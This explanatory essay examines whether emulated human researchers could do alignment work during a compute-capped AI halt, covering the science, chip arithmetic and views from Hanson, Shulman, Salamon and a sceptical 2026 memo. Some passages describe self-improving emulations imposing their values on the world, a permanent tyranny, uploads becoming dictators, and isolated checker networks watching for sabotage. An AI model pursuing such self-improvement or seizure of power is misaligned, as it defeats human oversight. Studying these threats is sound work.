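# How much computing emulated researchers would need under a cap on AI compute

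## Emulated researchers, compute caps and the quantities that matter

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a copy of a brain as software. A human emulation, which many writers call an upload, would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. Some people who want governments to halt frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) hope that emulated researchers could do the work that would make it safe to end the halt. Those researchers would run on the same kind of chips as AI, so a halt enforced by limiting chips would limit them too. Whether the plan could work therefore depends partly on how many chips one emulation needs, how fast it runs, and how many chips the law leaves for it.

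### What counts as an emulation

A program that talks like a person need not be an emulation of that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches the outputs of the original system, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than a brain. An emulation would have the memory trace itself, or would report that it had none.

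Much of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail, and the field has no agreed standard. A model can treat each neuron as a single point that sums its inputs and fires a spike, divide it into many electrical compartments, or simulate its molecules. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the online edition of the survey, sets a minimum of roughly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), a diversity of cell types, at least point neurons, and a time step fine enough to follow spikes. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) requires much more of a biologically faithful model: multi-compartment neurons, the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. Even the definition of a "whole brain" varies, from 90 percent of the neurons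 in the report to 95 percent in the online edition. Under the looser definition, a "whole" human brain could lack more than eight billion neurons.

Meeting these bars would not establish whether the emulation is the same person, or a competent one. The survey treats faithfulness as separate from its minimum, and Schons writes that the accuracy needed to preserve someone's identity is "absolutely unclear".

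### A scan and a set of rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo from the online forum LessWrong, usefully divides the technical problem into two parts. Its author relied on the survey for the science and on the AI model Claude for much of the arithmetic, so its figures are best taken as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The first part is a scan: a record of which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through what synapses, and how strongly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the wiring takes up about two petabytes (two million gigabytes), though the raw images would take up several hundred thousand times more. To get those images, technicians must fix the tissue chemically, section it and photograph it finely enough to tell one synapse from the next, which destroys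 the brain. Scanning a brain in one year would be a large but plausible industrial project. The memo estimates that it would need on the order of 16,000 microscopes, with $1–2 billion in components, using a method that first swells the tissue in a gel so that optical microscopes can resolve its synapses.

The second part, which the memo calls functionalization, is the set of rules by which neurons behave and change. The rules that operate over milliseconds are fairly well understood, since physiologists have known and tested the equations for electrical signalling for decades. Over minutes to hours, synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and over days to weeks the brain grows new ones and prunes old ones. Learning and memory depend on these changes, known as plasticity, but their rules are poorly understood. The imaging methods fine enough to show a synapse in detail kill the tissue, so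 nobody can use them to follow the same synapse in an intact brain over several days.

Most brain models to date therefore hold their synapses fixed, which is a serious gap if the aim is to emulate researchers. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue among Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the researcher known as davidad, raises the case of H.M., an amnesic patient who could not form new memories. An upload without plasticity might be like him, able to hold a conversation for a minute but unable to carry a research project from one day to the next. Plasticity rules that are only slightly wrong would do a different kind of damage. The memo's author expects an emulation with such rules to drift from its original much as people do under long-term medication, with altered learning, mood and personality. He is arguing by analogy rather than from measurements, but the drugs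 he has in mind act on the same machinery that modellers would have to get right.

### How far the science has got

Work on real animals gives a sense of the distance. The table follows the two editions of the survey and the guide by Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring at the level of synapses | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten data sets | basic movement in a simulated body |
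| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | images of the whole brain; tracing and checking still under way | swimming in response to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | correct predictions about feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | activity in patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
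| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | feasibility tests at human scale with simple neurons |

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and a laptop could easily handle its 300 neurons, yet Schons describes the behaviour of the best digital worms as limited and often inaccurate. BAAIWorm, a leading model of 2026, has fixed synapses, cannot learn and does not represent any individual worm. So even at the smallest scale, a complete wiring diagram has not been enough for an accurate emulation. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and the fly results are encouraging. A model of more than 127,000 neurons, which Philip Shiu and others built from the fly's wiring, correctly predicted how known circuits respond.

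The human row is easy to misread, because the test behind it is evidence about computers and tells us very little about minds. In that test, which Schons reports, a basic model of human size ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, the type of chip that also runs AI, and was 120 times slower than a living brain. The model had as many neurons as a human brain but did not copy any person's wiring, because nobody has mapped more than that one cubic millimetre, where experts have fully checked just 104 cells.

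*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a guess by Schons, from an article accompanying the survey, that the first human emulation model would be built by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons puts the error on that date at 20 to 50 years and assumes that work on brains of under a million neurons succeeds first. The memo's author doubts that even this model would be a copy of a particular person rather than a generic human brain with fixed synapses.

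### Why a halt leads some people to emulations

A halt on AI would give researchers time, which they would need to use to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system, especially one smarter than its makers, reliably do what people would want of it. MIRI (2024), a strategy update from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an international agreement to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. The institute acknowledges that regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to start again. One answer, which it credits to Nate Soares, is for researchers to pursue emulation, or some other enhancement of human thinking, instead of building general AI from scratch. The institute thinks this would be much less risky and that success would be easier to recognise.

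Under the plan, governments freeze AI. Scientists finish the scanning methods and the rules, test them on animals, and scan some volunteers, who would presumably include alignment researchers. Operators then start many copies and run them faster than real time. During the freeze, the copies work on alignment or on the policy that should follow it. The dialogue on davidad's proposal presents uploading as a "third way" beside slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive, since it would run the researchers themselves faster. Part of the attraction is that a copy of a human might be easier to trust than a new kind of machine.

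The freeze is essential to this. Without it, AI systems that are cheaper than emulations and easier to improve would probably overtake them, and the problem under study would keep changing. Sceptics and proponents agree on the need for a freeze. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which is sceptical of the plan as a whole, also finds that the case for emulations is strongest under a global moratorium. But a freeze could also delay emulations by decades. The paper's hopeful estimate that they might follow within a year or so of very advanced AI assumes that the AI would do much of the science, and under a freeze scientists would have to manage with whatever tools they had left.

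Some proponents want emulation to produce smarter researchers, as well as more and faster ones. MIRI reports that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability, and should first produce smarter people, perhaps by uploading. In a remark that a reader copied into the comments on MIRI's update, Yudkowsky says he no longer believes that this civilisation would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that humans are not yet at the level where thinking they have a solution is good evidence of having one. If that is right, ten thousand extra years of ordinary research might produce nothing but plausible mistakes. A count of research-years measures only the quantity of work, so a proponent has to answer this objection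 separately.

### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine does per second. The Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, does 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. Because the world uses many kinds of chip, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

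Much of an H100's AI performance comes from special circuits for multiplying large matrices, which brain models cannot use, according to the memo. Brain models also need enough memory to store every synapse. Two chips that count the same for AI may therefore perform quite differently when running an emulation, so a stock of chips measured in H100-equivalents is a less accurate guide to emulation capacity than to AI capacity.

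The speed factor is the number of seconds of brain activity simulated per second of clock time. An emulation with a speed factor of 1 runs in real time, and one with a speed factor of 5 lives through five years in each calendar year. The human-scale test ran at 1/120, so one day of experience would take about four months.

An emulation-year is one year as lived by one emulation, however long it takes on the clock, and it includes time spent not working. A researcher who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks works 1,920 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 22 percent. An emulation with the same habits would produce in one emulation-year what that researcher produces in one ordinary year. A very driven emulation might do twice as much. When the memo works out the cost of an emulation's labour, it wrongly counts each hour of running as an hour of work, even though the emulation also uses the chips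 while it sleeps.

Operators probably couldn't leave out sleep for long. Lack of sleep badly impairs memory formation, and an emulation faithful enough to learn as its original did would presumably need sleep too. Operators could instead save the state of a rested emulation, start a fresh copy from it each morning and shut that copy down at night. These copies would work for most of the time they ran, but the emulation would keep nothing from each day except what the copy wrote down. Saving chips also wouldn't settle the moral question of whether anyone should treat an emulated person this way.

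### The formula

Four quantities fix how much emulated life a stock of chips can supply:

**emulation-years per calendar year = stock × allotment × speed factor ÷ chips per emulation**

Under a compute cap (a legal limit on AI computing), the stock is the number of H100-equivalents that may lawfully run. The allotment is the share of the stock that goes to emulations. Multiplying the stock by the allotment gives the number of chips available to emulations. Dividing that by the number of chips one emulation needs gives the number of emulations running at once. Multiplying by the speed factor then gives the total years they live per calendar year.

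The round numbers in this example are invented for illustration. If a cap allows 10 million H100-equivalents to run, emulations get 10 percent of them, and each emulation needs 50,000, then one million chips can run 20 emulations. At twice real time, these live 40 emulation-years per calendar year, or 400 over a ten-year halt. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any input changes the answer by the same factor. If each emulation needed 5,000 chips, the halt would yield 4,000 emulation-years, and if each needed 500,000, it would yield 40.

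In the formula, the number of chips per emulation depends on the speed factor. Where arithmetic is the bottleneck, doubling the speed doubles the chips each emulation needs, so half as many fit and the total number of emulation-years stays the same. Where memory is the bottleneck, the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, and emulations can run faster without more chips until that capacity is used up. The output also depends on what the cap limits, which can be training runs, the total number of chips or the size of a single cluster. If the largest lawful cluster is too small to hold one emulation, the output is zero however many chips there are in total.

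The number of chips per emulation is the most disputed of the four inputs. The memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, but the figure changes by orders of magnitude with the level of detail, and experiments on worms and flies have not yet settled how much detail a working emulation of a researcher requires. The speed factor is also disputed. Some expect a small multiple of real time and others hope for much more, but no test at human scale has come near real time.

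Forecasters count the world's stock of AI chips, but how many would remain lawful depends on a treaty that no government has signed. The share allotted to emulations is a political choice, and hardly anyone has argued for a particular number. The memo calls 1 percent of the world's AI computing generous, which is reasonable while AI companies are competing for chips. Under a halt, the share could be much higher if the ban left chips idle. It could also stay low, because a ban only on training new models would let existing ones keep running, and a cluster big enough for emulations could also be used to train an AI.

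## The view that a small number of fast emulations would be enough

Supporters of the plan tend to begin by pointing out that an emulation with a speed factor of 100 would live a century in each year of a halt. A few well-chosen people, emulated at that speed and copied, might get more done in a short halt than a whole profession could in a long one.

This idea is older than the current debate about halting AI, and most of the people who developed it assumed that computing would be plentiful. A compute cap is meant to make computing scarce, so it helps to ask how many copies each version's author had in mind, how fast they would run, and on what hardware.

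### Davidad's proposal

The version closest to the plan for a halt is davidad's. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. The host of *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* compares it to Superalignment, OpenAI's proposal to build an automated alignment researcher. On trust, another participant points out that when human minds go wrong, they usually do so in human ways, which other people have some practice in spotting.

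The dialogue's numbers all concern the scan. Davidad starts from a central nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres and expands it elevenfold in each direction, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres of tissue. One microscope covers about 10,000 cubic micrometres per second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. The host puts the whole programme at 15 years and about $500 billion. The sceptical 2026 memo gives 16,000 microscopes working for one year, which is nearly 400 times less microscope time, so estimates differ by more than a factor of 100 even for this comparatively well-understood step.

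Davidad also describes a cheap route that would replace the microscopes with X-rays from 300 synchrotron beamlines (a synchrotron is a kind of particle accelerator) for about $3 billion. X-rays would show the shape and size of a synapse, but they are poor at telling apart the many kinds of protein in its membrane, and those proteins govern how the neuron responds. This route works only if scientists can learn to infer the proteins from the shapes. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that these proteins will be a blocker for the project.

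Davidad's plan depends on running researchers faster, but nobody in the dialogue proposes a speed factor, a number of copies or a quantity of chips. One commenter complains that everyone in the dialogue assumes the uploads could run. Davidad writes in the comments that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to form memories. They might still be enough if Factored Cognition is true, but he is very unsure that it is. Factored Cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small pieces, each for a worker who need not remember the others. Even if someone also solved plasticity, he doubts that uploading "saves the world", which is part of the reason he no longer pursues it.

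Like Soares and Yudkowsky, another commenter doubts that alignment researchers of ordinary ability would succeed, even if they ran faster. But this commenter expects that operators could upgrade the researchers once they were software.

### Copying the best worker

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined a world in which computers match the brain's power before anyone knows how to write human-level AI, so that copying a brain is the easier path. He supposed that one upload would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. On nanomechanical computers, which existed only as designs, an upload could then live in a body 7 millimetres tall, think about 260 times faster than a person and draw 16 watts. Billions of uploads could live and work in one high-rise building. A copy would know everything its original knew, so it could start work at once,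 and the population could grow as fast as factories could build new brains and somebody could pay for them.

Hanson's requirement is small compared with later ones. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic to run an emulation in real time, but holding it in memory would take about 1,600. The 2026 memo's estimate for one emulation is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Hanson's scenario therefore assumes both a small brain model and an exotic computer, and a government with only today's chips would have neither.

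He expected many copies to compete with one another until wages fell to the lowest level any copy would accept, and he did not conclude that a few copies would be decisive. Two of his asides also count against a research team of copies. He thought that members of a large family of copies would think alike, which would be a handicap in trades that depend on creativity. He also thought that an upload might go mad or lose its ability to learn new skills after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. At a thousand times real time, it would reach that point within a few calendar years, possibly within months.

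Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) argues for copies that cooperate. Shulman noted that people's productivity varies enormously with fatigue, boredom and distraction. The scheme described earlier restarts a rested copy each morning, whereas his would start a copy saved at its best moment for every short task and delete it afterwards. He thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. A longer job would need new saved states along the way, each taken after the emulation had learned something the next stage required. If he is right, the same number of emulation-years in the formula would contain several times as much work, without any more chips.

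Research is a hard case for this method because so much of it consists of learning. Commenters on davidad's proposal consider a copy of an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist's brain, made just before the exam and run with its synapses fixed. One guesses that the copy would do about as well in the exam as she would. Another agrees that it might, since most of her learning happened in the months of study beforehand, but doubts that a copy of a great physicist made the same way could write groundbreaking new papers. Shulman's saved states solve the problem only if the emulation can learn between one state and the next, which again requires working rules for plasticity.

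With enough hardware, operators could improve the emulated workers themselves. Shulman describes teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the best as the starting point for the next generation. Operators could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or surgery, and delete the many copies that came out impaired. Unlike reusing a rested copy, this takes a great deal of computing before it produces any research. It also requires copies that accept deletion or operators willing to delete them anyway.

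In Shulman's account, copies from one saved state would also share their original's motives. Operators could test those motives exhaustively before relying on them, and could replace each copy after a short period of work, before its values had time to drift. A group of any size, which Shulman calls a superorganism, could then pursue a single aim without the bargaining and defection that weaken human organisations.

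Shulman suggests a use for emulations that could help enforce a halt. Two governments that distrust each other could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology with joint inspection teams, made up of copies that each side had chosen and tested. Each side could safely admit the inspectors because they would regularly revert to a saved state and so could not carry a rival's secrets home. Shulman also points out that the same copies could staff a permanent tyranny. Both uses assume emulations cheap enough to replace human workers. If each emulation needed thousands of chips, human inspectors would be far cheaper, and a state would have reason to use emulations only if they were more trustworthy.

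### From a head start to a decisive lead

In a 2008 online debate with Hanson, Shulman had already explained how having faster and more numerous emulations could prove decisive. Suppose a project has just become able to run an emulated engineer for less than it costs to hire a human one. Until then it has relied on a few thousand people of mixed ability. From that moment, only computing hardware limits its workforce. A government that backed the project could give it a large share of the nation's server farms, letting it run "many millions of copies" at once in real time. Those copies would work on making emulation more efficient, and each improvement would let more copies run on the same machines.

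He put the feedback into a small model. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, in researcher-years already spent on it, *h* the quantity of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

**ds/dt = h × e**

where *e* itself rises as *s* rises. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *e* rises faster than that, the intervals shrink and growth explodes, and if it rises more slowly, they lengthen.

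Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run, and a compute cap would keep it fixed for as long as the cap lasted. In the steady-doubling case, cutting the hardware to a tenth makes each doubling take ten times as long. Shulman expected self-improvement to become very slow with much less hardware and to explode with ten times more. The model thus supports the optimistic view only when the project has ample computing, and it does not show how *e* depends on *s*, which nobody has measured.

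Shulman asks Hanson to imagine spending a hundred years on the relevant literature in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies running a thousand times faster than real time, and asks whether he could then build a superhuman AI within a month. The reading alone implies a speed-up of about 110,000. During their month of work, the million copies would live through about 80 million emulation-years. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, they would need as many chips as a billion emulations running in real time, which is ten trillion H100-equivalents at the memo's lower figure. Shulman meant the example to show how far Hanson's intuitions about the difficulty of AI might fail, not to forecast a compute budget, and neither of them was considering a world that rations chips.

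Hanson disputes the conclusion on economic grounds. He argues that information about progress leaks out, that rivals are never far behind, and that a firm that is good at making emulations is not necessarily good at making them cheaper. He also doubts that copies would be loyal ("Ever watch twins fight"). He thinks that, at most, a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution. Under an enforced halt, an international project would have fewer legal rivals to outrun, so his argument from competition would be much weaker, though information would still leak.

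Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky differ on how far the computing needed for emulations could be reduced, which matters a great deal when chips are scarce. Hanson expects teams to reduce it by several orders of magnitude fairly easily at first, by taking shortcuts and checking that the emulation stays sane. Yudkowsky doubts this is possible with software that nobody understands. He also argues that any technique that could reduce the computing a thousandfold without driving emulations insane could upgrade them too. If he is right, emulations that need so little computing would not stay at merely human ability for long.

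Anna Salamon's talk in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Shulman, applies the same reasoning to safety. She imagines a lead in emulation similar to the American lead of about four years in building the atomic bomb. Emulations running at a thousand times real time would then have four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures. She also thinks fast emulations could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing, because computers would seem slow to them. Hanson had also noticed that computers would seem slow to fast emulations, but he considered this a disadvantage because a slow computer is a less useful tool.

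Salamon adds the condition that there is "in fact a lot of hardware". *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book on a society of emulations, gives the rule of thumb that hardware cost is roughly proportional to speed over a wide range of speeds. One emulation running at a thousand times real time would therefore use as many chips as a thousand running at real time, and do the same total amount of work. At the memo's lower estimate, it would need 10 million H100-equivalents, the entire capped stock in the worked example above.

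Even if a few fast emulations need as much computing in total as many slow ones, there is a good reason to prefer the fast ones. A single fast emulation can do, one after another, the tasks that a thousand slower copies would do side by side. The copies can't always divide up the fast emulation's work, because some steps need the results of earlier ones, and much of what one copy learns never reaches the rest. So for the same chips, speed should be at least as useful as numbers, provided that machines can run emulations that fast, which is far from settled.

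In the most dramatic version of the step to "decisive", emulations make themselves smarter. Shulman credits this idea to Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described an emulation that finds ways to increase its own intelligence, uses the gain to find more, and finally imposes its values on the world. Bostrom presented this as a danger. If ordinary researchers running faster would not be enough, the plan for a halt needs something like this ability, at least in a mild form. *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman, 2012) likewise describes emulations multiplying, speeding up and creating more capable successors, but on the condition "if computation was abundant".

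### Short runs during a long pause

Some supporters propose more modest uses that would need much less computing. One is to run an emulation of a person for only about twenty seconds at a time, as a check on that person's thinking. If the copy soon regretted a step in the reasoning, the original would learn of it almost at once and could go back. Fixed synapses would matter less over twenty seconds than over a month, and no copy would have to carry out a whole research project. But the emulation would still have to run much faster than the original for the check to work.

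The same supporters would like AI development to pause while people enhance their own intelligence, but they worry that a pause cannot last. As computing gets cheaper, a dangerous training run needs less money and fewer machines, so regulators have to watch smaller and smaller buyers. A long pause would give brain science time to catch up, but it would be hardest to enforce in its later years, when the first emulations might be ready. Fast emulations appeal to these supporters partly because they could do a lot of work in the short time left.

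The supporters also argue with more cautious people about whom to upload first, though both sides accept that the first few emulations would hold unusual power. Careful selection might keep dangerous people out, but one objector notes that a group chosen for philosophical skill would hold views very different from the public's, and that the public might oppose the project for that reason. He would prefer a pause of several decades to work on the philosophical questions. He finds uploading a few chosen candidates somewhat acceptable but "a lot scarier", because power corrupts.

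### The same power as a reason to stop

Other people agree that a true emulation would be extremely useful but conclude that nobody should try to build one, because they object to the years of research that would come first. They also see some danger in a finished emulation, since a fast, self-modifying upload would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. They would accept that danger, given the risk that AI already poses.

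According to this argument, scientists will produce partial emulations before a complete one, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron or a good account of how one region of the brain learns. AI developers are well placed to use these pieces to build more capable AI, and they would need only the parts that make brains clever, while emulators would also need everything else that makes a brain human. Since complete emulation is very hard, a given project is more likely to stall partway than to finish, with the useful pieces already public. If the argument is right, solving anywhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem does harm, and a project does good only if it is finished.

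Each possible solution has drawbacks. A secret project could withhold its partial results, but it would have to be very large and stay secret for many years. A project could avoid the brain's learning rules, which are probably the most dangerous part, but its emulations would then be accurate for only a minute or so and unable to learn. It could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in its knowledge, but the result might think like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge, because it is much easier for training to find a rule that works than to find the one humans use. Such a program would be less human than a true emulation and possibly no less capable, which undermines the reason for trusting emulations.

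Salamon recognised that advances in computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which emulation depends on, would also speed up brain-like AI. She left open which would gain more. The strongest objections to the view that brain-like AI would gain more come from people who want to map the brain's wiring. They think a map would reveal little about how the cortex learns, which neuroscientists can already study in small samples, but a good deal about the older structures behind human drives such as compassion. That knowledge might help with alignment even if nobody ever ran an emulation. Critics of emulation are less sure of their case against mapping alone, and some concede that it may be safe.

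A halt would weaken the critics' argument, since AI developers could not lawfully use a new idea from neuroscience in a large training run. The argument would still have some force, because a better learning algorithm reduces the number of chips that a dangerous system needs. If research on emulations produced such an algorithm, regulators would have to lower the compute cap to keep the halt effective, and the emulations would have fewer chips to run on.

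## The view that emulations would be too few, too slow and too costly

The sceptical 2026 memo makes the fullest case against the plan. It argues that emulations will arrive after AI has become dangerous, and that each would use too many chips to be worth running. It makes one exception, for a world that has agreed to stop developing AI.

Damon Binder, a senior analyst on the biosecurity team at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, almost certainly wrote the memo. LessWrong's topic page *Whole Brain Emulation* lists it under the name djbinder, with the date 28 April 2026, and links to a post on the blog Defenses in Depth. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, members of the team use the blog to share internal research. Binder's staff page, *Damon Binder*, mentions a physics doctorate and earlier work on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

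Binder worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. He writes that the ideas are his and that he edited the main text extensively, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the calculations behind the chip and cost estimates. He added this explanation after a commenter warned that readers tend to dismiss posts written with AI. The commenter agreed that emulation was a bad investment, and the only other comment is Binder's reply, so nobody has challenged his numbers in the comments.

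### Late, and outclassed on arrival

Binder expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s. More money would help only slowly, because the field spends perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year and could not quickly hire and train enough people to spend a billion. Some people who favour a pause also compare the two timelines, and conclude that campaigners should work for the pause itself instead of relying on emulations.

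If AGI did come first, its owners could set it to work on emulation. Binder thinks it would make the tracing of neurons almost free and greatly improve the design of experiments, but cells and chemicals would take as long as they do now. He divides the remaining work into steps that mostly have to happen in order:

- Finding the rules by which neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, since lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments.
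- Scanning and emulating a mouse, to test the rules, would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a person would take another 2 to 4 months, even with a huge number of microscopes working at once.

These ranges add up to between 7 and 20 months. Binder estimates about six months if almost everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, and easily more than a year otherwise. A careful team would want to go slower still, because the scan destroys the brain and the team could not go back to record an important protein it had missed. Binder suggests that they might want to practise on several species first, including monkeys.

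The first emulations would then need tens of thousands of H100s each and run at no more than about five times real time. By that point AI would already be doing much of the world's mental work, and Binder sees no reason for its progress to stop at the level that makes emulation possible. He also doubts that a brain is an efficient design for thinking, because evolution had to build it from slow chemistry and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. A faithful emulation would still have to reproduce all of that activity. He concludes that emulations could be worth running only for tasks that specifically require a human.

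This argument compares emulations with AI that people can safely use. Supporters of a halt want one because they think nobody can yet make such AI, so they don't think the cheaper alternative is available. Binder replies that an emulation may be no easier to trust than AI.

### Distilling an emulation into a cheaper network

Distillation, which here means training a small neural network to reproduce what an emulation does, could reduce the computing needed. Binder cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 FLOP/s might be enough to match the brain's abilities. Binder's own figure for a detailed emulation is 300 to 1,000 times higher, even after all the savings he allows. If distillation reduced the computing to Carlsmith's estimate, and memory needs fell in proportion, one emulated researcher might need a few dozen chips, and a capped stock of chips could supply hundreds of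 times more emulation-years.

Whether distillation could work depends partly on what the small network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, trainers could use the spikes going in and out of each region, which would give them a great deal of data from each hour of running the emulation. They would get far less if they could use only what the emulated person says and does. Binder guesses that distillation could capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost. He is much less confident that it could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months or years, which a research project depends on. To record that development, operators might have to run the full emulation for years of subjective time. At five times real time, ten years of experience would take two calendar years, and the operators would be putting a person through those ten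 years to generate training data.

Binder says he could not usefully estimate how far distillation would go. Distillation is also a training run, and under a halt a compute cap might forbid a large one. The distilled model would be closer to the language model trained on a diary than to an emulation, so operators would save chips but lose much of their reason to trust it.

### What would an emulation be for?

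Binder lists four properties that might distinguish an emulation from an ordinary AI system: it is a particular person, it has human values, its abilities have known limits, and the public might trust it more. He gives little weight to the last two, because engineers could build limits into an AI, and living people with AI tools could sit on any oversight body that needed a human. The first two properties support three possible uses.

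**Copying trusted people.** The plan for a halt relies on this use. Besides the expense, Binder doubts that the copy would still be the person everyone trusted. He compares wrong plasticity rules to long-term medication because there are signs that the rules are sensitive to small chemical differences. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) impair the formation of memories, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, so an emulation with the wrong rules might still hold a sensible conversation.

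From this evidence, Binder concludes in one passage that the emulation is recognisably the same person with an altered personality, and in another that uploading may produce someone "effectively drunk or insane". The milder outcome need not ruin a research programme, since many people do demanding work while taking antidepressants, but the severe one would, as would serious memory loss. Nobody has run a human emulation with plasticity, so there is no evidence yet about which outcome is more likely. Checking would also be difficult, because the original would have died in the scan and testers would have to compare the emulation with recordings and friends' memories.

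Binder also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have spent far more effort on testing it. An emulation is software too, and its operators could record the activity of every simulated neuron, though they might not be able to interpret the record. Binder is right that a person known to be honest in ordinary life has never faced anything like being copied and restarted.

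**Making an emulation smarter.** Soares and Yudkowsky hope emulations can be made smarter, but Binder's drug evidence counts more heavily against this. If small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, making that person much more intelligent is a far larger change with less predictable effects. Binder thinks engineers would find those effects harder to understand in a brain than in a system they had designed. Everyone else would also have to stop improving AI in the meantime, which he considers unlikely without a global moratorium.

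Researchers could study a few emulations to learn how human values work, and use the findings to align AI. This needs far less computing than running emulated researchers. But people differ, so a fair sample might require many scans, each of which kills someone. Language models trained on human writing already contain a rich picture of human values, and scientists can interview living people and run experiments on them. Binder adds that neuroscientists would probably learn anything useful about the brain's reward circuits long before they finished an emulation.

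One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update asked how much an upload would cost and how useful it would be, but nobody offered a figure. He argued that a safe project would need committees of uploads and layers of error-checking to keep any single upload from becoming a dictator, and he questioned why a project with those safeguards should start with humans. He preferred a set of simple networks in which one proposes an answer and others, strictly isolated from it, check for sabotage. He argued that a brain can't be partitioned this way because everything in it connects to everything else.

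The other commenter replied that he would identify with an emulation as he never could with an AI, and that an emulation that behaved like a human would be aligned with him "by definition". This explains why he would welcome emulations but doesn't show that they would be safe, since some humans, such as dictators, are dangerous. The first commenter answered that inaccuracies, upgrades and thousands of years of lived experience would turn the emulation into something else, weaker than a purpose-built AI but still dangerous.

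The objection that emulations would drift over thousands of years is hard to reconcile with Binder's objection about speed. An emulation running at five times real time would live fifty years during a ten-year halt, which is within the range of an ordinary career. If Binder is right about speed, drift over thousands of years is not a reason to reject the plan, although errors in the plasticity rules could still cause damage much sooner.

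### The exception for a moratorium

Binder also estimates the chance that emulations will prove useful during a global moratorium. He gives a 10 percent chance that they are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people provide some safety benefit that nothing cheaper can. If they are, he gives a 10 percent chance that world politics permits a moratorium, which makes the combined chance 1 percent. He presents both estimates as rough guesses and offers no evidence for either.

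He then asks what a donor would gain by paying for emulation research now. He estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, since AGI would soon redo most of the work. The gain matters only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed during exactly those 0.3 months. Let *T* be the number of months needed to build the first emulation, *D* the number of months saved, and *h* the chance per month that the moratorium collapses, which he takes to be constant. The extra chance of having emulations before the collapse is roughly

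**gain = h × D × e^(−hT)**

where *e* is about 2.718. The factor e^(−hT) is the chance that the moratorium lasts for *T* months, and *h × D* is the chance that it collapses during a short period of *D* months. If the moratorium is very stable, *h* is tiny and the emulations arrive in time anyway. If it is very unstable, it collapses before they are ready with or without the donor's money. The gain is greatest in between, when *h* = 1/*T*, and there it equals

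**largest gain = D ÷ (e × T)**

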